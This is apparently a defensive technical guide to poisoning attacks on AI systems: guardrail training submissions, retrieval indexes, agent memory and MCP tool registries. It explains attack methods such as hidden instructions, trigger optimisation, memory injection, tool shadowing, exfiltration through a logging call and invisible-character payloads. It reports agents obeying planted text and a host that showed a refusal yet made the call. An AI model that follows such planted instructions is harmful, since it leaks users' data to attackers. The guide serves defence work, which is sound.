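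The researchers also targeted the names of AI products, as an attacker might do to harm a competitor. In one run, the guardrail blocked 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT and under 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. In another, it blocked 98% of ChatGPT queries and 19% of Claude queries. How much the blocking spread to other products depended heavily on the training settings. With a smaller batch size, a guardrail poisoned to block Gemini queries blocked 98% of them, but also 47% of Claude queries and 56% of ChatGPT queries. Even then, it blocked fewer than 1% of general queries, so a test on ordinary traffic would have missed the problem.

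The hidden instruction was essential. Without it, 1% poison aimed at product names produced false positive rates of only 6% to 9.5%. Results for a broad attack on everyday queries are less clear, because Huang and colleagues report false positive rates of 39% to 50% with 5% poison in one place and up to 88% with 1% poison in another.

They also showed that poisoned submissions can make a guardrail miss real attacks, with false negative rates of up to 96%.

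All of this took place in a laboratory, and there is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned a live guardrail this way. Before publishing, the researchers told the developers they thought might be affected.

### How false alarms loosen a guardrail

Owners tolerate little blocking of harmless work. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier guardrail system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which was enough to limit its use.

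An owner whose guardrail starts blocking customers will probably raise the threshold, which will let more real attacks through. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason an attacker might cause false positives. The other easy fix is to exempt the affected topic, which could be even better for the attacker. If the retailer stops checking messages about legal complaints, anyone can get instructions past the guardrail by writing them as a legal complaint.

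The calibration step in rapid response could loosen the guardrail without anyone deciding to. Suppose the old guardrail refused 1% of harmless messages, legal complaints make up 1% of the traffic, and the poisoned guardrail blocks every complaint. The complaints alone then account for the full 1% refusal rate that the calibration allows. If they score higher than everything else, the calibration will raise the threshold until the guardrail blocks almost no other message.

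An update can also increase false alarms without any attack. In Anthropic's test, an honest update raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, and Anthropic suggested adding more harmless biology examples. A small rise is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and engineers who see one may adjust the threshold without looking at the submissions.

### Screening the submissions and the variants

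One of the two defences Huang and colleagues tested was a language model that inspected each submission before the variant writer received it. It flagged 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. For the two kinds of poison that were hardest to detect, it missed 24.1% and 18.5%.

At the average rate, about two of the 18 poisoned submissions would get through, and the published results do not show whether two would do any harm. To get 18 through, an attacker would have to send about 175, and the detector would flag more than 150 of them. An owner who looked at those flags would realise something was wrong, but might miss it if the flagged submissions were deleted without review.

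As with poisoned traces, the owner should discard flagged submissions whole. When the researchers tried to remove only the hidden instruction, 35% of the correctly flagged submissions ended up empty and 56% still contained remnants of it.

The other defence replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The model ignored the hidden instructions, and the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. The researchers tested it only on that subject, with fixed instructions they had written by hand. They warn that an attacker who keeps adjusting the instructions until they work could do much better, and they cite successful adaptive attacks on SecAlign. A more resistant model may also write less useful variants.

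The variants are worth checking too. In the false-positive attacks, the poison was harmless text labelled as an attack, so a judge that checks whether each variant is really harmful should find much of it. Sangfor's system already does this and sends mislabelled items back for rewriting. However, nobody seems to have tested such a check against deliberate poison, and Huang and colleagues point out that a strict filter could also remove the unusual variants that make the method useful.

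Adding harmless examples helps only if they cover the right topic. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each risky training example with a harmless one that looks similar, and Sangfor does much the same. If an attacker labels harmless legal questions as attacks, correctly labelled legal questions would contradict the attacker's labels, but the guardrail's owner would have to know that law was the target. The attacks on Huang and colleagues' guardrail still worked even though its training data included 3,000 general harmless queries.

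The safest option is to keep outsiders' text away from the variant writer. A staff member can work out how a reported attack operates, describe the technique and write new examples. Sangfor partly follows this approach. Its security team confirms each new threat and prepares a description with at least 30 examples, which a model turns into about 4,000 training items. For new forms of attack, the model extracts rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests from Sangfor's own collection, which reduces the reported attack's influence on the subject matter of the training items.

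This takes about two hours of staff time per update, and each update lasts 16 to 24 hours. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats over two months. Ming and colleagues say they keep human confirmation because it makes the process "hard to poison". That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the model still reads the collected examples.

### When the average hides a total failure

Suppose the retailer tests each update on 10,000 harmless messages and rejects any with a false positive rate above 2%. An attacker has poisoned the latest update so that it blocks questions about warranty law.

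| Topic | Test messages | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty law | 100 | 1 (1%) | 98 (98%) |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 99 (1%) | 99 (1%) |
| All messages | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 197 (1.97%) |

The update passes, although almost nobody can now ask about a warranty. The overall rate is

F = Σ wₖfₖ,

where wₖ is topic k's share of the test messages and fₖ is its false positive rate. Warranty law has a share of 0.01, so even complete failure adds less than one percentage point.

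Published tests can miss failures confined to one topic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) accepts a guardrail update after a test on 300 labelled items, with a tolerance of five percentage points on each measure. An update could fail on every item in a topic that makes up 4% of the test and still be within the tolerance. In 100 trials that added a new kind of harm to the traffic, an update passed in 79, but it improved detection on held-out data in only 44 of those 79. *DriftGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in live monitoring. On a collection of online comments, a monitor of the overall distribution raised no alarm, but a separate monitor for identity-related harm did.

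The retailer could test each topic separately with 2,000 harmless messages. It could choose 200 groups by topic, format and company name, put ten messages in each, and investigate any group in which the guardrail blocks two or more. If the normal false positive rate is 1%, this would cause about one needless investigation per update. The test would almost certainly catch the failure on warranty law, and would have about a 98% chance of catching the weakest of the five subject attacks, which caused a 47% false positive rate.

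The harmful test set needs the same split, because an update can also make the guardrail miss one type of attack. As with a downloaded model, passing these tests does not rule out a backdoor.

### Tampering with rules, thresholds and packages

An insider who can edit the guardrail's settings doesn't need poisoned examples, because they can weaken it just by changing a threshold or adding a one-line exception.

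Small changes to the wording of a guardrail's rules can greatly affect what it blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber that compares each request and reply with a written list of what the agent is for. One round of edits to that list cut the share of forbidden messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7%, and a malicious edit could presumably raise it. Uber also keeps a shared list of known attacks for all its agents, so a bad entry there would affect every agent at once.

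Exceptions to guardrails can be legitimate. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exempting vetted customers from some classifier actions when their work requires it. Anthropic monitors those customers and can switch the checks back on. It also recognises that someone could steal an exempt customer's access key, and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

There seems to be no public case of an attacker secretly changing the rules, threshold or exception list of a live guardrail. That is only weak reassurance, because such a change wouldn't cause a crash that would alert anyone.

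On 11 May 2026, however, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a popular Python guardrail toolkit, on PyPI. Security researchers found it within about two hours, according to *CVE-2026-45758* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes a worm that stole credentials and tried to spread to every package it could reach. The security company Gurucul reports that the maintainers traced the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token.

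Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45758* reports that the maintainers found no evidence of user data leaving through their own systems, but this does not rule out theft from computers that installed the package. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6*, tells users to treat those computers as potentially compromised and replace every credential on them. None of these accounts mentions altered guardrail rules. Attackers used this security tool to steal secrets, as they did with the compromised Trivy scanner. A guardrail is particularly useful for this because it reads most of what the agent reads and sends.

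### A safer way to release updates

Uber's release process is the most detailed one in the published work. With some additions for poisoned submissions, it could work like this for the retailer:

1. **Quarantine.** New attack reports go into a store that the training system cannot read. Staff limit how many examples may come from one source, and they keep near-duplicates and variants from the same campaign together, so that the same attack does not end up in both the training set and the test set.
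2. **Draft.** A member of staff or a program proposes the change in a copy of the guardrail's settings. At Uber, the program that proposes changes cannot edit the test labels, approve its own work or touch the live version.
3. **Test.** The new version must pass fixed harmless and harmful test sets, split by topic and format, as well as a recent sample of live traffic.
4. **Approve.** A second person reviews the change. The reviewer should see the new threshold, every added exception and the results for the worst group, as well as the average.
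5. **Release in stages.** The new version first runs in shadow mode, where it makes decisions on live traffic but does not block anything. It then goes to a small share of users.
6. **Roll back.** The previous version stays ready, and the team restores it if something goes wrong.

Shadow mode is especially useful against poison aimed at a narrow topic, because the retailer does not have to guess the topic. It can collect the messages that only the new version would block and look for what they have in common. If warranty questions make up one message in a thousand, a trial on 20,000 messages should include about 20 warranty questions.

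The live sample needs careful labels. If the retailer treats the old guardrail's decisions as correct, it will carry over that guardrail's mistakes. Uber has a stronger model judge each message without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with some where they agree.

Pal and colleagues at Uber report that their guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. But they assumed that nobody had compromised the system's own components, and did not test the release process against poisoned submissions. The guardrail also does not inspect the agent's intermediate actions, so it could miss a hidden tool call followed by a normal reply.

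Rolling back is easiest if each version starts from the same clean model. Sangfor retrains from its base model every time, using all the data it has kept, so it can discard a bad update without passing its effects on to later versions. The retailer must also remove the bad examples from the stored data, or it will train the next version on them again.

An attack may spread while these steps are under way. A temporary text-matching rule can provide protection until they are finished. In Peng and colleagues' tests, such rules, written by a model, cut the success of known attacks more than fifteenfold after one example of each, but did much worse on altered versions. Before a rule goes live, a person can read it, test it on harmless messages and set an expiry date.

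## Controlling what enters a retrieval index or an agent's memory

A guardrail flags text that seems dangerous, but a false help article can look ordinary. If an article in the retailer's wiki gives the wrong address for warranty claims, the agent will email customers' order records to that address, and neither the article nor the email will contain anything unusual. The retailer therefore has to control what enters its retrieval index. It also has to control what enters the agent's memory, which works in much the same way.

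### How a passage reaches the model

The retailer's software builds and uses the index in four steps:

1. It splits every document into short passages. For one of their tests, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
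3. When the agent searches for something, the software turns the query into a vector as well and scores every passage for similarity.
4. It adds the k highest-scoring passages, often about five, to the model's input along with the query.

A common score for a query q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

s(q, p) = E(q)·E(p) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖),

where E stands for the embedding model. The score is close to 1 if the two texts are about the same thing. It does not depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

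Suppose the agent searches for the address that handles warranty claims, and the software fetches the top three passages. The scores here are invented:

| Passage | Score | Fetched? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: repeats the query and gives no address | 0.93 | Yes | None |
| Planted: asks the same question and gives the attacker's address | 0.88 | Yes | The agent may send the claim to the attacker |
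| Genuine article on warranty claims | 0.82 | Yes | Gives the right address |
| Genuine article on receipts | 0.71 | No | None |
| Planted: gives the attacker's address deep in a text about freight | 0.42 | No | None |

Only one of the three planted passages is harmful. A poisoned passage does harm only if the software retrieves it for the target question and it then changes the model's answer or action. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

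One experiment tested separately what gets a planted passage retrieved and what makes the model give the attacker's answer. It used real search questions, with five passages planted and five retrieved for each. Passages that only repeated the question filled all five places, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Passages that only argued for the false answer took 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages that did both took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

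Such passages are easy to write and hard to filter out. A language model wrote the false part in two or three tries, and the other part was the question itself, which legitimate FAQ pages also contain. The passages state false facts and give no instructions, so a filter that looks for injected instructions won't catch them. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because each passage was worded differently. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate only to between 79% and 93%.

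### The first experiments

*PoisonedRAG* (February 2024) showed that a very small amount of poisoned text can compromise a very large index. Five months later, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to agents and added a trigger.

| Experiment | Clean passages or records | Poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 5 per question | 97% |
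| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 5 per question | 99% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 5 per question | 91% |
| AgentPoison, driving agent | About 23,000 | 20 | 57.5% |
| AgentPoison, question-answering agent | 10,000 | 4 | 68.5% |
| AgentPoison, healthcare agent | 700 | 2 | 61.6% |

The PoisonedRAG figures come from testing PaLM 2, now an old model, on 100 questions per collection. The size of the index hardly matters, for much the same reason that clean traces do not dilute poisoned ones. Passages about other topics never reach the model, so they cannot offset the poisoned one. The poison also had almost no effect on 1,000 other questions. The retriever returned a planted passage for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

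When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that could search several times before answering, the success rates fell to 72%, 58% and 52%. These rates are still high, but they measure only wrong answers, not how often an agent would leak data.

In AgentPoison, the attacker plants records of past tasks and also has to get a trigger into the user's request, which an outsider often cannot do. Chen and colleagues choose the trigger by minimising

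L_uni + λ·L_cpt,

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_uni is low when requests with the trigger lie far from all the normal ones, and L_cpt is low when they lie close to each other. The trigger thus moves a request into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, where its nearest neighbours are the poisoned records. In 81% of tests, every record the agent fetched was poisoned.

The paper's headline success rate of over 80% matches that retrieval figure. The average rate of actual harm was about 63%, and even this may be too high. One healthcare agent running on Llama 3 took the attacker's action in under 8% of the cases where it had retrieved the poisoned data, yet its measured harm rate was 69% of cases. That agent got only about a third of ordinary tasks right, so its own errors probably caused some of the harm.

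*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only if the poisoned passages fetched outnumber those with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG results are probably consistent with this. When they fetched 50 passages, of which at most five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, but most of the other 45 passages probably didn't contain the answer. Protection depends on the number of good passages about the question, so a tidy help wiki, which has only one article on each rule, offers little.

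### An index that the agent writes itself

Much of the newer work attacks agents' memories. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as a cycle with two steps. Before session t, the system fetches

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t),

the stored items that suit the user's request x_t. After the session, it updates the store to

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t),

where τ_t is the session's trace. The second step is the dangerous one. The trace includes web pages, emails and tool outputs, so people with no access to the store can still influence what goes into it.

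Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, needs a memory that all users share. In the healthcare version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now under patient B's number. The agent reasons from this claim, and the system stores the question with the reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes, and the agent keeps reasoning the same way because it now retrieves its own earlier records as examples. Eventually the memory contains questions about A with no note attached, paired with reasoning that leads to B. Someone who later asks about A gets B's records, which is both a privacy leak and a medical danger.

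Across a healthcare agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later victim queries went wrong. However, the memories were tiny, starting with four records or none, and the tests used 10 to 15 attack queries alongside 30 to 50 harmless ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of patient records, but only from 96% to 89% on the other. On the shopping agent, it barely changed.

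*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) describes an attack that exploits an agent's tendency to copy what worked before. The researchers prepared 100 harmless records of data-analysis tasks and 10 poisoned ones that presented bad practices, such as skipping checks or uploading data to an outside server, as safe and proven solutions. A document given to the agent contained code that built a memory store from all 110 records.

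On 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent fetched (47.9%) were poisoned, though poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The agent kept the top results from both a keyword search and a vector search, so either one could retrieve a poisoned record. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but their figures cover only what it fetched. The attack also requires an agent that runs code it finds in a document, which is a more urgent security problem than memory poisoning.

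### Memories that wait

A planted memory can go weeks without affecting an agent's behavior. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one that stays dormant until the user makes a matching request, such as asking the agent to send an email, and may then lead the agent to add the attacker's address.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage of such an attack on six recent models. The attacker controls only a document that the user opens. It contains text designed to make the assistant save a false "fact" about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. These are the results for memories meant to change what an agent does, when the model itself decides what to save:

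| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% to 97% |
| The system fetches it for a related request | 96% | 94% | 94% to 98% |
| The agent acts on it once fetched | 79% | 60% | 60% to 89% |

The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Nearly all the difference between models came from the first stage, planting the false memory. Once the memory was stored, even the most resistant model acted on it more than half the time. Memories aimed at stealing data were among the harder ones to plant.

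The attack also worked on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in 24 of 25 attempts on each. Pulipaka and colleagues chose those 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

Yang and colleagues put one poisoned tool result into the first of a series of tasks, ran GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, and counted the later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim. The share was between 8% and 21%. After a language model had refined the poison for each memory system, it was between 9% and 46%.

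The results depended heavily on the memory system. Four of the five systems stored some version of the poison in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, perhaps because it reduces each session to a few extracted facts. Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short statements of how things are related, which often left the poison out. When an agent acted on a planted memory, the system recorded that action too, so deleting only the original record may leave copies of the poison behind.

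A memory already full of harmless history gave much better protection. With about 48 earlier conversations in memory and tasks from four different fields, the poison affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks. In the worst system, however, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series of tasks. This matters to the retailer because a single email can be enough to leak a customer's record.

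There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a Microsoft report from February 2026 on people planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, of the most extreme scenario, in which a dormant implant later makes many agents destructive at once.

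### One employee or one bulk import

Zou and colleagues list insiders among the people who could poison a company's private index. An employee with edit rights to the retailer's wiki can test a false article on the agent within minutes. An outsider can only add passages that compete with the right answer, but the employee can also change the genuine article so that it no longer contradicts the false one.

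A careless import can have the same effect without any attack. Suppose the warranty department moved two years ago, and a colleague loads 3,000 old forum posts into the index, including a dozen that give the old address. If the software fetches five passages, four of them may give that address. Whoever controls it now will receive customers' records.

There are no published measurements of accidents like this. The nearest evidence is PoisonedRAG's test of passages that argued for a false answer but contained nothing extra to help the search find them. These passages produced the false answer on 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. Each passage targeted a particular question, so random forum posts would cause false answers less often on average. A popular mistake could cause them more often, though, because many posts repeat it.

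A bulk import can also put private data into the index. If it includes old support tickets, the agent's answer to one customer may include another's address.

### Who may write, and whose text counts

Each of the usual defences covers some of these routes and leaves others open:

| Defence | False article by an employee | Record planted by another customer | Document that the user opens |
|---|---|---|---|
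| Write permissions | Only with a second approver | No | Only if outside text cannot cause a memory write |
| Trust levels by source | No, because staff rank high | Yes, if customers rank low | Yes, if software enforces the levels |
| Separate store per user | No | Yes, unless someone steals the account | No |
| Review of new records | Perhaps | Partly | Partly |
| Separate answers and a vote | If enough good passages remain | If enough good records remain | Rarely, because the false memory may have no rival |

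**Write permissions** are straightforward for a wiki. The retailer can limit who edits articles that the agent reads, require a second person to approve changes to anything involving money or addresses, and keep bulk imports in a separate index until someone has checked a sample. Memory is harder to control because the agent writes it, and whatever the agent has just read can influence what it saves. Having a separate program write the memories helps a little. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, this cut the rate of saving action-changing memories from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5 setups, but only from 88.5% to 82.5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

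**Trust levels** can work in two ways. The weaker way is to mark outside text and tell the model not to form memories from it. For memories meant to change how an assistant talks or what it prefers, this cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 formed them from 99.8% to 4.6%, but DeepSeek's rate only fell from 96.2% to 78.8%. Optimised warnings in the system prompt did better at first, but failed on some models when the attacker adapted, with Kimi K2.6's rate rising from 6.2% to 64.6%. The stronger way is to attach the source to each record and have ordinary software apply rules based on it, such as never fetching a customer-written record when the agent is choosing where to send data. This doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but none of these studies tested it.

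Srivastava and He suggest a stricter version, also untested, in which the agent signs each record of a task it has completed and ignores any record without a valid signature. This should keep the agent from using records that someone else's code wrote into the store. It would not stop MINJA, where the agent itself produces the malicious records and would therefore sign them.

**Separate stores** remove the shared memory that MINJA needs. They are probably the most worthwhile of the five for a retailer, since one customer's notes rarely belong in another's session. The drawback is that the agent can't learn from one customer how to help the next. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around the separation by hijacking the victim's account, but that is much harder than asking a chatbot unusual questions. Separate stores do not help if the victim's own agent reads a poisoned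 document.

**Review** of new records depends on how well the reviewer knows what to look for. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect incoming queries. A prompt that described the exact trick caught 261 of 270 attack queries on the healthcare agent and none on the other two. A general prompt to look for anything risky caught 53 of 135 attack queries on the shopping agent, with no false alarms in 50 harmless queries. On one of the healthcare sets, the same prompt wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

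At the 39% detection rate in the shopping result, a retailer that deletes only flagged queries would leave about nine of an attacker's 15 queries stored. But if the flags were independent, almost every attacker would trigger at least one, so the retailer should hold back everything from any flagged account. Filters can also admit records that become harmful only when combined with others or after a later trigger, according to research cited by Yang and colleagues.

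Another option is to let memories expire. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing the rest. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker using MINJA can get around expiry by planting the record shortly before the victim arrives.

### Answering from each passage and taking a vote

The last defence limits the damage from poisoned passages that do get in. The software asks the model the same question ten times, with a different passage each time, instead of giving it all ten passages at once. The model may answer "don't know", and the software takes the most common answer. A poisoned passage can then affect only one of the ten answers. If the model read all the passages together, the poisoned one could change how it reads the others, for example by including a claim that they are out of date. Srivastava and He mention an attack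 that needs only one poisoned text.

Suppose the software fetches ten passages about the warranty address and two are poisoned. Both vote for the attacker's address, and the result depends on the other eight:

| Clean passages with the right address | Clean passages with no answer | Votes for the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | Right address, 8 to 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | Right address, 3 to 2 |
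| 2 | 6 | 2 | Tie |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Attacker's address, 2 to 1 |

The vote therefore depends on fetched passages with the right answer outnumbering the poisoned ones. A majority of clean passages is not enough, because some of them may not contain the answer. If each clean passage has an independent 50% chance of containing the right address, at least three of the eight will contain it about 86% of the time. If the chance is 25%, this happens only about 32% of the time. If there is only one genuine article on the subject, anyone who can plant two poisoned ones can win the retailer's vote.

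An attacker who knows about the vote will plant more passages. The five passages that PoisonedRAG plants would fill nearly every place in a search that fetches five. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that voting can hardly stop AgentPoison, because the records the agent fetches are usually all poisoned. The retailer can make this harder by giving each author or source one vote, however many passages it supplied. A dozen copied forum posts would then also count as one vote, if the import recorded where they came from.

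The vote takes ten model calls instead of one and loses some accuracy. Some questions may need two articles, such as one that gives the normal return period and another that lists the exceptions for sale items, so no single passage leads to the right answer. The size of the loss is unclear because neither PoisonedRAG nor AgentPoison measured a vote. As a rough guide, if an agent answers 90% of questions correctly, 15% of questions need two articles and the vote fails on all of those, its accuracy drops to about 77%. The retailer can measure its own loss by running a few hundred past questions with and without the vote.

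That loss would be hard to accept for everyday questions, so a vote makes more sense for the few lookups that decide where money or data goes, and a person should decide any tie or narrow result. A simpler fix works for something like the warranty address, which changes once every few years. The retailer can put it in a setting that only two named people can edit, so the agent never has to search for it.

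## Admitting tools and skills from public registries

The retailer can decide who edits its help wiki, but every tool it installs lets a stranger write part of what the model reads. Suppose it installs a free parcel tracker from a public registry so that its agent can answer questions about late deliveries. The model then reads text written by the tracker's publisher in every session, and the publisher's code may also run on the retailer's machines.

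### What the model reads after an installation

In MCP, tools come bundled in programs called servers, which run either on the user's own machine or on the publisher's. The software that runs the agent, which MCP calls the host, requests a list of tools from each server, with a name, description and expected inputs for each tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) traces what four popular hosts do next. The host merges the lists from all its servers and sends the result to the model along with the system prompt and the conversation. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, and the host runs it. The model has no access to the tool's code, so it has to rely on the description alone.

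A tool can therefore do harm even if the model never calls it. The model has to read every description to choose between tools, and it may treat a sentence in one tool's description as an instruction about another tool. If the parcel tracker's description includes a false statement about where the email tool should send messages, the model will read it when a customer asks for a confirmation and may call the genuine email tool with the attacker's address. The tracker never runs, so its log stays empty.

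Li and Gao call this tool shadowing. They tried it on their own test servers with an adding tool and an email tool. It worked with nearly every model they tried on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but sometimes displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Three of the four hosts show only a short summary by default, so the user would see that an email had been sent but not who received it.

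Skills give their publishers even more direct influence, because a skill is meant to be read as instructions. An agent gives those instructions roughly the same authority as a user's own prompt (The Hacker News, 2026). Instruction files in a project folder work in much the same way, even though nobody installs them.

### Five ways a tool can be bad

"Malicious tool" can mean several different things, and a check for one may miss the others:

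| Problem | What the attacker controls | What happens | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious description | The text of the attacker's own tool | The model takes an extra action, such as passing on a private file | The exact text that the model receives |
| Malicious code | The program behind the tool | The program steals or damages data when it runs | The code, or its network traffic |
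| Lookalike name | A registry entry that resembles a trusted one | Someone installs the wrong tool, or the host calls it | The publisher's identity |
| Interference | The description or name of the attacker's own tool | A trusted tool runs with the wrong inputs | The inputs to the trusted tool |
| Change after approval | A later version, a remote server or a linked page | Any of the above | A comparison with what the reviewer approved |

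Descriptions and code also give an attacker access to different data. A tool's code can usually open any file the agent's software can open, but it receives the conversation only if the agent passes it in. A malicious description can make the agent pass the conversation to the tool.

### An extra call that copies the session

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, measured how often this works. Their attacker runs one server, which the user has enabled next to a useful one such as GitHub's or PayPal's. The attacker's server offers a logging tool, and the description of another of its tools contains an instruction to log each finished task. A normal session and an attacked one look like this:

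(t₁, …, t_k, r) becomes (t₁, …, t_k, t_log, r),

where t₁ to t_k are the tool calls that the task needs, r is the reply to the user, and t_log is the extra call. It carries the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's answer and the agent's reply.

The researchers tested five servers with four models, using 555 requests. In two of the 20 server-model combinations, GPT-5 could not produce valid tool calls. In the other 18, the agent made the extra call in 62.6% to 100% of sessions, and between 77% and 96% of the copied fields were accurate. The completion rate for the original task changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18. In the other two, GPT-5 on GitHub and on the map service Mapbox, the agent made the extra call every time and its completion rate fell by about 20 points. The attack also worked in single demonstrations on Cursor and Claude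 Desktop with somewhat newer models.

The usual defences barely helped. Without a defence, GPT-4o made the extra call in 62.6% of GitHub sessions. Wrapping outside text in reminders of the real task reduced this to 59.6%, and tracking dependencies between tool calls reduced it to 60.5%. Another model that inspected the descriptions first rejected 11% of the malicious ones, but the rest still succeeded 55.4% of the time.

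One of the two detectors missed all 100 malicious tool descriptions. The other flagged 91 of them but also flagged 136 of the 159 legitimate ones, because legitimate descriptions are full of instructions too. A good description explains when to use the tool, what to do first and which inputs to supply, so a filter that looks for instructions will reject most of the registry.

Checking a tool's description also doesn't control what the tool returns later. Li and Gao made their tools fail deliberately and return error messages that asked for a private file. On GPT-4o, this request worked in 20% to 80% of attempts when it was in the tool's description, depending on the host, and in 80% to 100% when it was in an error message. These figures come from only five attempts per combination, but they suggest that a tool with a harmless description can still mislead the agent the first time the agent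 calls it.

### What the approval screen leaves out

Most hosts ask the user to approve a new server. In the July study *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether the approval screen matches what the model receives. Rashidi built a malicious server with eight kinds of attack. Some put malicious text in the tool's description, and others in an input's description, an error message or a default setting. One used characters that standard fonts do not display but a model still reads.

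| Result | Attacks out of eight |
|---|---|
| The text reached the model's input | 8 |
| A simple keyword filter missed it | 4 |
| The text was invisible on the approval screen | 1 |
| The protocol forced the user to approve again | 0 |

Only the attack with invisible characters got past both the filter and the screen. The last row matters more for the retailer because one of the eight attacks showed a harmless definition at approval and a malicious one afterwards, and MCP does not require the host to ask for approval again.

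Rashidi tested whether the text was delivered, not whether any model obeyed it, and simulated the approval screen by removing invisible characters instead of capturing the screens of real products. Repeating the experiment with three server libraries gave identical results, which is not very surprising, since the protocol is designed to pass on descriptions. But the study does suggest that the retailer's software could easily check for hidden text by rejecting any definition that contains characters a person cannot see.

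### Malicious code and the scanners that look for it

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied tools' code rather than their descriptions. They asked language models to write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour and kept those that worked in a test environment and were not too similar to earlier ones, which left 1,300 malicious tools. They then hid that code inside 5,727 real tools from public registries. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all still did their advertised jobs. With commercial models, each working malicious tool cost between one and four cents, and the models' safety training did not stop them from writing the tools.

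They tested six scanners on the results, along with 1,147 repositories of presumably harmless tools. The table shows the two behaviours that matter most here, for malicious code hidden inside real tools. The false positive rates are averages of the published rates for each category of tool.

| Scanner | Missed: sends the tool's inputs out | Missed: sends local files out | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
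| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 13% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 60% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 49% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 20% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66% | 36% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 9% | 8% | 66% |

Hu, Jia and colleagues conclude that existing scanners do not work well, which is a fair summary of the results across all 13 behaviours. Cisco's scanner missed every tool that planted false records in the agent's database and 90% of the tools that searched for stored passwords. But it is rather good at catching tools that send data out. Suppose the retailer considers 1,000 tools, of which 20 secretly send data out. At these rates, Cisco's scanner would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about six harmless tools. Using all six scanners would catch one more but wrongly flag over 640 harmless tools.

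Combining the scanners gives the best overall accuracy in the study, 81.4%, but a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%, because 86% of the test set was malicious.

Miss rates in practice are probably higher. Hu, Jia and colleagues placed the malicious code where it would run on every call, to make sure the attack worked. A real attacker can make it run only for a particular customer or on a particular date, or leave it out of the package and download it later.

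### Lookalike names and abandoned listings

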